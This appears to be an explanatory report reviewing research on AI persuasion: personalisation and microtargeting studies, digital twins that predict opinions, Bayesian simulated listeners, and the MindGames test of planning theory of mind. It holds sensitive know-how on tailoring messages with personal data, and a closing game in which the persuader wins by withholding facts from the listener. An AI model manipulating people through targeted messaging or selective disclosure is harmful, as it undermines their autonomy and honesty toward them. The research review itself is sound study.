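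A system could practise persuasion on other AI systems or on large numbers of people. Other AI systems are cheap to practise on, but an argument that works on them may not work on a person. Practising on people is expensive, and each attempt is hard to score. When a system practises writing code, tests show within seconds whether the program passes, but a listener who types "you've convinced me" may just be trying to end the conversation. Companies that run chatbots already hold huge numbers of conversations, some of which contain such remarks, so reliable scores may be scarcer than text.

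Hackenburg and colleagues' results show that AI systems can do better than human experts in short typed conversations, despite any lack of practice. The objection may still be right about steering. If the systems did better mainly by supplying more information, as the researchers think, they could have done so without being especially good at reading a listener and adjusting to their reactions.

Text contains the work of many skilled persuaders, and some people argue that this alone could make a system more persuasive than any one of them. Most people are susceptible to someone, even though the best salesperson, preacher or politician fails with most people. A system that could imitate them all might succeed with nearly everyone. How much it gained would depend on how far their audiences overlap. If three persuaders each win over 30% of listeners, a system that matched all three would win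 over 30% if they persuade the same people and 90% if their audiences don't overlap at all.

- If they all win over the same people, combining their skills adds nothing, and the system also gets 30%.
- If success with one has no bearing on success with another, the system could win over about 66% (1 − 0.7³).
- If each wins over entirely different people, it could win over 90%.

Some of what makes these people persuasive won't work in a text chat. Charles Manson, who led a murderous cult in California in the 1960s, controlled his followers with drugs as well as talk, and a threat from a large man in a doorway is more frightening than the same words on a screen. The system can also reach the higher figures only if it uses the right approach with each listener. If it doesn't know which approach suits a listener, it has to guess or try several in turn, and the listener may leave after the first.

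## Whether knowing the person makes a message more persuasive

The obvious way to find the right approach for a listener is personalisation, which means using information about her to tailor the message. Some researchers and commentators expect this to make AI far more persuasive, while others think people are too alike for it to add much.

### The arguments for and against deep personal knowledge

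Those who expect large gains from knowing the person point out that most people have left years of posts, purchases and messages online. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, cite studies in which AI systems inferred personal traits from Facebook likes, Reddit posts and credit card spending. A canvasser has no time to read ten years of a voter's posts, but an AI system could read them in moments and write privately to each voter about what that voter cares about most.

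A persuader who knows someone well may also learn where her wishes conflict. For example, she may want both quiet streets and a quick drive to work, and the persuader could emphasize whichever wish suited the campaign. Some proponents think a persuader with enough data could change a person's mind more effectively than she could change it herself.

Fitting the message to the person is standard advice. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, quote a textbook that describes it as perhaps the most important lesson in persuasion. Political campaigns use personal data to choose messages for individuals or small groups, a practice called microtargeting.

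The opposing view is that people respond to the same arguments in much the same way. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, writes that political science research consistently finds that political advertisements have small and uniform effects. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research suggesting that a message that persuades one demographic group usually persuades the others too. If figures on road deaths are the best argument for a speed limit with both drivers and cyclists, a persuader gains nothing by knowing which group someone belongs to.

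Sceptics also expect each extra piece of data to help less than the one before. A persuader that knows a listener's age, job and party already has much of what it can use, and the listener's thousandth post will probably reveal little that the first hundred didn't.

### What a perfect match would be worth

The value of personalisation is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of the single best message for everyone. If E(m, i) is the effect of message m on person i, then

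value = average over i of [max over m of E(m, i)] − max over m of [average over i of E(m, i)]

Take two groups of equal size and two messages with these effects, in points:

| Message | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Best message for each group | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Either message alone averages 4 points and perfect matching gives 5.5, so personalisation is worth 1.5 points.

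A real persuader will sometimes misjudge who belongs in which group. People who get the wrong message move by 3 points in group 1 and 2 points in group 2, an average of 2.5. If the persuader matches correctly 70% of the time, the average effect is

0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 4.6 points

If the persuader is wrong about three people in ten, the gain over a single message falls by more than half, from 1.5 points to 0.6. At 50% accuracy the gain is zero, and below that personalising works less well than sending everyone the same message.

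The persuader needs to be even more accurate when one message works better on average. In the earlier example of parents and the 20 mph limit, sending everyone the safety message moved people by an average of 9 points, and perfect matching moved them by 10.5. With the wrong message, parents moved by 5 points and everyone else by 4, an average of 4.5. Matching that is right 70% of the time would therefore move people by 8.7 points, less than the safety message alone. The persuader would have to be right more than 75% of the time to do better than that message.

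In other cases, even perfect knowledge of the person doesn't make a message more persuasive. Suppose message C moves the two groups by 8 and 4 points and message D moves them by 5 and 3. C is better for both groups, so the best choice is to send it to everyone. The average effect is then 6 points with or without personal data, even though the first group moves twice as far as the second.

Showing that some people are easier to persuade therefore doesn't show that personalisation works. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to an AI system once a week for four weeks. Participants reported larger changes of opinion if they trusted AI more, were more agreeable and extraverted, or enjoyed mental effort more. This could help a persuader decide whom to approach, but it doesn't show that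 trusting people need different arguments from suspicious ones.

An AI system can write a new message for each listener, so it has far more than two to choose from. A larger set may contain a better message for each person, but it may also contain a better message for everyone, so the value of personalisation can rise or fall.

Experiments can measure only how much a particular persuader gains from particular data about a person. If personalised messages do no better than general ones, there may have been nothing to gain from personalising, or the persuader may have chosen the messages badly.

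### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues' experiment is the most often cited evidence that personal data help. It used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, so its results are mainly of historical interest. Between December 2023 and February 2024, the researchers recruited 820 people in the United States for online debates with another participant or with GPT-4. The 30 topics ranged from whether to keep the penny to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. Software assigned each person a side. The debaters had four minutes for opening arguments, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

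In some debates, one side received six facts about the opponent: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, its opponents had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards its view than people who debated a human without them had of moving towards that human's view. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.3% higher than in the same human debates, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

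An 81.7% rise in the odds that someone moves towards their opponent's view means a smaller rise in the share of people who do. If half the people who debated a human had moved, the odds would be 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.7% gives 1.817 to 1, or about 65% of people, and raising them by 21.3% gives about 55%.

The larger figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person, and later papers have sometimes misreported it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% in the published 2025 version as the gain over a persuader without personal data, when it was the gain over human debaters. The paper also describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

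Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data isolates the data's effect. The odds were about 1.5 times as high with the data (1.817 ÷ 1.213), but this ratio is very uncertain because each group had only 150 debates. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that it could be anywhere from about 1, meaning no gain, to a little over 2. The experiment provides some evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that six basic facts help in a live debate.

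Human debaters who received the same personal information were no more persuasive than those who didn't. Listeners moved slightly away from them, but that may have been chance (p = 0.38). Salvi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 used personal information far more effectively than people did.

### Tailored messages against general ones

Hackenburg and Margetts tested GPT-4 on many more people, but with a single message instead of a debate. Their 8,587 participants, all in the United States, first reported ten attributes such as age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words, each supporting a position on one of four issues. Most participants got a message tailored to between one and nine of their real attributes. Others got a message tailored to attributes they didn't have, a general message written without personal data, or no message. The table gives the persuasive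 effects in percentage points.

| Issue | Wrong attributes | Correct attributes | No personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did no better than general ones, and the 1.37-point gap between them may be chance (p = 0.226). On China and NATO, the general message was clearly better. Each additional attribute used for tailoring added an estimated 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

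A persuader that matched messages to readers perfectly would never do worse than the general message, because it could always send that message. GPT-4's worse results on China and NATO must therefore come from the messages it wrote when it had personal data. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes that put readers off. They also suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it.

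The researchers tested one model with one set of instructions, and they did not conclude that personalisation can never work. They expected that its advantage might be larger in a conversation than in a single message.

In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues tested both messages and conversations in two experiments, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' social and political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion, or in a randomly chosen direction for most neutral people. Some people read a general message, while others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their background and views, using details such as age, religion, income, occupation, city and party. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. It argued directly with one group and used motivational interviewing with the other, a counselling technique that asks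 questions to help people find their own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

The persuasive effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The tailored message and the direct conversation did about as well as the general message, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest. GPT-4 had the listener's personal details and six turns to use them in both kinds of persuasive conversation, but neither kind was clearly more persuasive than one general message.

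These experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they make a very large gain from personalisation unlikely but could have missed a smaller, useful one. For example, if the general message moved people by 3 points and the tailored one by 4, personalisation would have increased the effect by a third, but the experiments might not have detected the difference.

The design may also have limited the gain. Argyle and colleagues summarised each message in a sentence, compared the summaries, and found that GPT-4 had made largely the same arguments in every version. They wanted this so that they could compare ways of presenting an argument rather than better and worse arguments. But knowing a listener might also help a persuader find an argument that works on her and not on others, and the experiments provide little evidence about that.

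*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of 76,977 people, also found (2025) that personalisation added little.

Tailoring worked better when researchers first measured how different people react. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes an experiment Ben Tappin and colleagues published in 2023. More than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements about a US immigration bill or universal basic income, or joined a control group. The researchers used the responses to train a model that predicted which advertisement would work best on each kind of person. They then showed over 5,000 new people the advertisement the model chose for them, the one that had done best overall, or one picked at random.

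Choosing advertisements by a single characteristic of the viewer, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. If the best advertisement moved people by 4 points, targeted ones would move them by up to 6.8. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. The gain varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common type of campaign.

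This is close to the comparison in the formula, because the alternative was the advertisement that had worked best in a large test. The result shows that people sometimes differ in what persuades them. Tappin and colleagues could learn how from thousands of measured reactions, while GPT-4 had to guess from its training, which may explain why it gained so little from similar data. The result also gives little support to the idea that each new detail about a person makes a message stronger.

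### Why studies of personality look more favourable

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used AI to tailor political advertisements to readers' personalities instead of their demographics. Across four studies, people found advertisements that matched their personality slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimate that going from a typical mismatch to a full match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, and that going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more.

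Both estimates compare better matches with worse ones, which can exaggerate what a persuader gains by personalising. In the example of messages A and B, correct matches average 5.5 points and incorrect ones 2.5, a difference of 3. But a persuader who didn't personalise would send everyone the same message and average 4, so personalising gains only 1.5 points, half that difference. The choice of comparison also matters in Hackenburg and Margetts' results, where correctly tailored messages scored 1.71 points more than wrongly tailored ones but 1.37 less than general ones, although neither difference was statistically significant.

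*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared correctly and wrongly personalised donation appeals with general ones in two studies. Wrongly personalised appeals did worse than general ones in both studies, possibly because readers felt the appeal was meant for someone else. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than general ones in only one study.

Simchon and colleagues also measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not how much their opinions changed. These two measures can give different results. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality while it asked for charitable donations. This changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

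Some of the psychological evidence avoids these problems. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues that compared messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or ideology with unmatched messages. The matched messages scored higher on perceived persuasiveness and on behavioural outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate.

Teeny and Matz drew on this research to criticise Hackenburg and Margetts, arguing that a model given only simple demographic facts would inevitably have little useful information, and that rich psychological data would have helped more. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain them, unlike most psychological data. They added that they had measured attitude change directly,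 in a large randomised experiment, which several of the studies cited against them had not. But they agreed that their result didn't rule out gains from richer data.

Researchers still disagree about whether tailoring a message to a person makes it more persuasive. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, call the benefits of microtargeting well established. In three studies, they found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of advertisements tailored to personality. If that advantage is real, telling people they are being targeted may not protect them much.

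Studies can also overrate personalisation if they lack a comparison group that doesn't receive it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots adapted their answers to people's political preferences. In an after-the-fact analysis, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. Such an analysis can mislead because people who are open to persuasion may tell the chatbot more about themselves, which gives it more to personalise with. Lin and colleagues included a group without personalised answers in a fourth experiment, and personalisation no longer showed an advantage.

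### Longer histories and chatbot memory

None of these experiments gave an AI system years of someone's messages, so they don't test the boldest claims about personal data. Few studies of AI persuasion have examined personalisation of any kind. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used it.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested richer data over a longer period. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot received a summary of each person's answers to a survey (median 26 minutes) about their personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances. For a second group, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received neither.

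Both personalised groups felt much more strongly than the third group that the chatbot knew them and had adapted to them, but they felt no closer to it and found it no more competent or useful. All three groups came to like the chatbot more over the five days, so familiarity mattered more than personal data.

After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the third group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got to know it. But on the first day the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember. It had only the instructions to personalise, which alone may have caused the difference. The group whose chatbot had the survey data caught up over the following days.

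At the end, the researchers asked everyone to judge the chatbot's suggestions for new uses of a household object. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation, but no more of the impossible ones. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

The chatbots gave advice and had no assigned position to argue for. A system that used the same information to win people over might have had more effect, or might have annoyed them more. Five days of conversation also provide far less information than the years of data that proponents have in mind.

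The value of stored personal data is harder to measure in a conversation, because a chatbot that starts without any can gather it from what people type. If someone mentions her children in her first reply, the chatbot has information that a campaign would otherwise have had to look up or buy. A profile may therefore help most in a single message and less as a conversation goes on. Hackenburg and Margetts expected that conversation might instead increase the advantage, since it gives a persuader more chances to use the information it has. Either way, keeping personal data private protects people less once they start explaining what they think.

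## How well AI predicts people's reactions

Personal data help a persuader only if it can work out from them how the listener will react. Researchers test AI systems on four kinds of prediction, and reports of success at one often read as if they were about another. A campaign for the 20 mph speed limit might want to know

- which of several messages will raise support most on average,
- what a particular woman thinks of the limit now,
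- how far a given message would move her, or
- how her view will shift after each reply in a conversation.

Her husband may know exactly what she thinks of speed limits and still have no idea what would change her mind.

A percentage of correct predictions is hard to interpret on its own. If 70% of people support a policy, a program that answers "support" for everyone is right 70% of the time. People also don't always give the same answer twice, so even perfect information about someone's views wouldn't make every prediction correct. A fair test compares the AI system's accuracy with that of a simple guess and, where possible, with how often people repeat their own answers when researchers ask them again.

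### Which message works best on average

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans and 476 measured effects. GPT-4 received the material participants had seen, the questions, and profiles of invented people with an age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology, and estimated how each person would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated groups' average answers.

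GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 means that forecasts and results rise exactly in step and 0 means that they are unrelated. Human forecasters did no better, and combining their forecasts with GPT-4's worked better than using either alone. *Nature* published the study in July 2026. In a commentary, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

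Exaggeration doesn't matter to a persuader who only wants to pick the best message. If two messages really move people by 4 and 2 points and the forecasts are 8 and 4, the choice is still right. But the exaggeration would mislead a campaign deciding whether either message was worth the cost. Forecasts can also understate differences. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes how a small OpenAI model predicted how often a typical user would click on each version of the news headlines in thousands of experiments. Its predictions recovered only 39% of the real differences.

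The correlation of 0.85 covers experiments on many subjects, so some of it may come from knowing which subjects produce large effects. Suppose two messages about speed limits move people by 1 and 2 points, and two about an unfamiliar tax move them by 10 and 11. A forecaster who predicts 2, 1, 11 and 10 picks the worse message on both subjects, yet the correlation between predicted and actual effects across all four messages is 0.98. A campaign has usually settled on its subject and needs to choose between messages about it.

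Political professionals aren't good at predicting which messages will persuade people. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public and practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The practitioners did no better than the laypeople (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). An AI system could therefore predict these effects better than professionals without being very accurate.

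Experts did much better in an experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.87 between the results and the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Combining forecasts cancels many individual mistakes, so a single expert would probably have done worse.

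Forecasts seem weaker outside surveys. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an article in the German newspaper taz about the *Nature* study, GPT-4 was much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments, which observe people in everyday settings. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with worse results on complex social issues. More training on human responses may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and the models got better at predicting how answers are distributed in studies new to them.

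### What a particular person thinks

A digital twin is a language model that receives data about a real person and answers questions as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI voice interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. Participants also completed the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire on American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart.

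The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers withheld the answers the model had to predict and dropped questions that largely repeated the interview. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of simple guesses and with the participants' own consistency.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
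| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts added about one percentage point to the most common answer. The interview and survey together closed two-thirds of the distance between that answer and people's own consistency:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

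Some reports divide a twin's accuracy by the person's consistency, which makes the result look better. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) mentions a score of 85% on this measure for twins based on two-hour interviews. In Park and colleagues' current data, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% (59.3 ÷ 79.5) without using any information about individuals.

Deleting a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so much of the gain came from a modest amount of information. This fits the sceptics' view that each extra piece of personal data helps less than the last, at least for predicting opinions.

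Richer data did not improve predictions of what people did with real money. Participants played five economic games in which they could, for example, share a sum or keep it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with both interview and survey data was off by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the sample's average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated choices were too close to those of players who only want to maximise their earnings. A fundraiser using these simulations might predict a listener's politics well but not how much she would give.

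Other tests of digital twins have had less favourable results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports an average correlation of 0.20 between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented. A correlation of that size accounts for 4% of the variation between people's answers. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal data.

These results may differ from Park and colleagues' partly because the questions were different. Park and colleagues' simulations did well on social attitudes, which can be predicted well from other attitudes, but badly on the games. More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a test set with 500 answers from each of more than 2,000 people, plus 88 further answers to predict, and notes that such broad coverage alone doesn't produce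 a faithful twin.

How researchers supply the data also matters. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports on AI twins of 500 members of a long-running German survey panel, tested on 183 withheld answers. Giving the models a record of a person's past answers worked better than giving them a written summary of the person. Letting the models reason before answering helped them rank people more accurately but did not make them give the right answer more often.

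A digital twin can have a small average error without capturing anything specific to the person it simulates. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models' predictions of personality scores stayed close to how people usually score. Twins can also do poorly on average error but well on correlation. In Park and colleagues' data on personality traits, scored from 1 to 5, simulations based on demographic facts were off by 0.65 on average. Predicting the sample average for everyone would have given the same error, yet the simulations' scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the participants' own. Adding the interview and survey reduced the error to 0.47 and raised the correlation to 0.86. The error for people's own repeated answers was 0.30.

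### Why group forecasts can succeed where individual ones fail

Mistakes about individuals often cancel out in a total. Suppose 60 of 100 people support the speed limit, but their digital twins give the wrong answer for 20 supporters and 20 opponents. The simulated poll still shows 60% support, although 40 twins are wrong. Predicting "support" for everyone would have been right about just as many people. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a test that can reveal such mistakes. Each member of Pew's survey panel has a twin, so the researchers can see which groups and questions a model gets wrong.

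Averaging has a similar effect on forecasts of persuasion. In an invented example, a forecaster's predictions have a correlation of 0.85 with the true average effects of many messages. Those averages differ from one message to another with a standard deviation of 3 points. Individual changes vary much more, with a standard deviation of 20 points around each message's average. If n people see each message, the correlation between the forecasts and the measured averages is

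0.85 × 3 / √(3² + 20²/n)

| People averaged for each message | Correlation with the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 |

Every row uses the same forecasts. They look excellent with 1,000 people per message because the differences between individuals almost average out. For individuals, the forecasts account for less than 2% of the variation in how much people change.

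Park and colleagues' participants and their simulations also took part in five published experiments. Simulations based on a short self-description matched the person's survey answers 59.7% of the time, about as often as guessing the most common answer would. Yet both these simulations and those based on interviews predicted effects that had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the real effects. Five experiments are too few for a precise estimate, but a model can apparently rank experiments by effect size without predicting each person's survey answers well.

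### How a particular person will change

Predicting a change is harder to test, since nobody can observe an individual effect directly. Published tests of digital twins mostly measure something easier.

Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a study from September 2026 in which 1,511 Serbian adults said how they would respond to 56 invented social media posts. Twenty-seven AI models received information about each person and predicted whether that person would like, dislike, comment on, share or ignore each post. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, which is less accurate than always predicting the most common response (79.3%).

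In a second experiment, the best models predicted only whether each person would like or dislike a post. The researchers measured accuracy separately for likes and dislikes and averaged the two, so that a model couldn't score well by always answering "like". The best models scored about 65.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. They could tell people's tastes apart to some extent, but more detailed profiles barely helped. Predicting these reactions correctly doesn't show that a post would change anyone's opinion, because people often like posts they already agree with.

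Park and colleagues' experiments measured changes only as averages across all participants. Simulations based on both interview and survey data exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and those based on demographic facts by 8.2. So a model can answer most questions as a person would and still greatly overstate how much people respond to new information.

Noise in the ratings makes it hard even to recognise a good forecast. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, or a variance of 625. On General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation between participants' answers two weeks apart was 0.76. If the remaining 24% of the variance is noise, each rating has a noise variance of 150. A measured change contains the noise from two ratings, so if the true individual effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, a perfect forecast of them would have a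 correlation with the measured changes of only

10 / √(10² + 150 + 150) = 0.5

Experiments that ask several questions within one session have less noise, so the limit on prediction accuracy could be higher. Without an estimate of that limit, a correlation of 0.3 could mean either a poor forecast or a fairly good one.

### How beliefs move from turn to turn

Most studies collect a rating only before and after a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) also collected one after every message from the persuader, a method they call PersuasionTrace. The persuader was GPT-5, and most of the text conversations they analysed had four turns.

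The listeners fell into two groups. Forty-four hardly moved, ending an average of 0.04 closer to the persuader's side on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 ended an average of 0.44 closer, typically after moving a long way early on, drifting partly back and then settling. The researchers sorted people by the changes they reported, so the groups don't show how much of each change the persuader caused. Asking for a rating after every message may also have affected the answers.

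Moore and colleagues then built a simulated listener around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs that each have a probability. A change in one belief alters the probability of the beliefs that depend on it. For example, a listener might think there is a 40% chance that the speed limit saves lives. If she would support it with a probability of 80% if it does and 30% if it doesn't, her overall probability of support is

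0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50

If a message raises the first probability from 40% to 60%, her support rises to

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

So a 20-point change in the belief about deaths moves her support by 10 points. To simulate the listener, a language model first splits each message into claims. The program then adjusts the beliefs each claim concerns, making larger changes when the claim is relevant or uses the style of argument this listener responds to. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

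The researchers compared the Bayesian listener with an ordinary language model told to play a listener. Another model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and ratings and scored how human each listener seemed. The Bayesian listener scored 81.3 out of 100, real people 80.0 and the ordinary model 64.7. A high score doesn't show that a listener would react as a particular person would.

A smaller test came closer to predicting individuals. The researchers matched 76 people on their starting beliefs about one subject, then compared their final beliefs with the results of simulated conversations. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian listener, 0.145 for the ordinary model, and 0.151 when another person with similar starting beliefs served as the prediction. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot because the differences are small and they had few people to compare.

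Doing better than another person's result is also a low standard, because that person's own quirks add to the error. If results within a matched group follow a bell curve, predicting the group's average would give an error of roughly 0.107, about 29% smaller than using a random member's result. A simulation would have to beat that figure to show that it captured more about a person than their starting beliefs. Neither test measured how accurately the simulation predicts a given listener's next rating. The simplest forecast, no change, would often be close because about half the listeners' ratings barely changed.

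The Bayesian listener's clearest advantage was that empty repetition did not easily sway it. The researchers programmed a crude persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. In one conversation about internet censorship, this repetition moved the ordinary model's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03. Across 27 subjects, the crude persuader ranked second of six against the ordinary model, ahead of four advanced AI systems, but last against the Bayesian listener. A persuader that practised on the ordinary model could therefore learn to repeat claims rather than argue for them.

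Linear probes track persuasion through the numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the model's internal numbers. Researchers set the weights w and the constant b using conversations whose outcomes they already know. They can then calculate a score at each point in a new conversation to see where the listener appears to have been persuaded.

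*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) reports that signs of successful persuasion appeared only in the last one or two turns of AI-generated conversations, whereas in human conversations they peaked around the middle. This is another sign that simulated listeners change their minds at different points than real ones. Probes also need much less compute than asking a language model about each conversation in a large collection. However, they detect persuasion in existing text, which is easier than forecasting the effect of an unsent message.

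### Which prediction a persuader needs

A campaign that sends everyone the same leaflet needs to know only which message works best on average. If it has ten candidates whose effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points, choosing the one with the best forecast beats choosing at random by about

1.54 × r × s

where r is the correlation between forecasts and true effects, and 1.54 is how many standard deviations the best of ten typically lies above the average. With s = 2, a correlation of 0.85 is worth 2.6 points and a correlation of 0.2 is worth 0.6. Forecasting average effects is also what current models do best, and it has obvious uses for harm. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination. A model that refuses to write such posts may still rank posts that someone else has written.

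To choose a message for a particular listener, a persuader must predict how each option would change her view. Predicting her present opinion helps the persuader decide whether to approach her and which objections to expect, but not which message to send. The best evidence on digital twins is about how well they predict present opinions, so we can infer little from it about how much they would add to personalised persuasion.

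In a conversation, an AI persuader can ask the listener what she thinks instead of predicting it. To choose its next reply, it needs a rough idea of which argument will help. Predicting her ratings several turns ahead is useful only if an early reply affects what will work later.

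## Whether persuaders need to plan across a conversation

An early reply can undermine a later one if it tells the listener something she can't unlearn. For example, a campaigner for the 20 mph limit might mention to a driver that speed bumps also prevent deaths, and the driver might then argue for speed bumps instead. To avoid this, the campaigner would have to find out what the driver knows and wants before choosing what to tell her. This requires planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model of another person's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them.

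*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a persuasion game that a persuader can win reliably only by planning in this way. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the game to test whether an AI system needs such planning to persuade people.

### Predicting behaviour without understanding its causes

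In a classic test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she isn't looking. The person taking the test has to predict where she will look for it. They can get the right answer, the basket, from the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. Moore and colleagues call this associative theory of mind, because it links situations to behaviour without considering the mental states in between. Someone using causal theory of mind treats Sally's belief about the marble and her wish to have it as the causes of where she looks.

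Both give the same prediction here, but the difference between them matters when someone wants to change what Sally does. A person who understands the causes can work out that telling her about the box will send her there unless she no longer wants the marble. Language models have passed many tests like this one, but some did worse when researchers slightly altered the stories, which suggests they were relying on familiar patterns.

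### The game

In one MindGames scenario, three proposals for AI policy would each affect safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A and knows all nine effects. The listener likes all three things but knows only five of the effects. In this version of the researchers' example, with some details invented to complete it, she knows that C would speed up development and that four other effects are nil. She doesn't know that

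- A would speed up development,
- C would reduce safety,
- B would speed up development, or
- B would increase public trust.

If she adds a point for every improvement and subtracts one for every harm, her choice depends on which of these facts she hears.

| What she knows | A | B | C | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five effects she starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also the facts about A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
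| All nine effects | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader therefore has to tell her the facts about A and C and keep quiet about B. Praising A is not enough, since that only brings it level with C. Telling her everything makes her prefer B, and a persuader who works by correcting each mistake in the next reply can't correct this one, because no fact remains that could change her mind.

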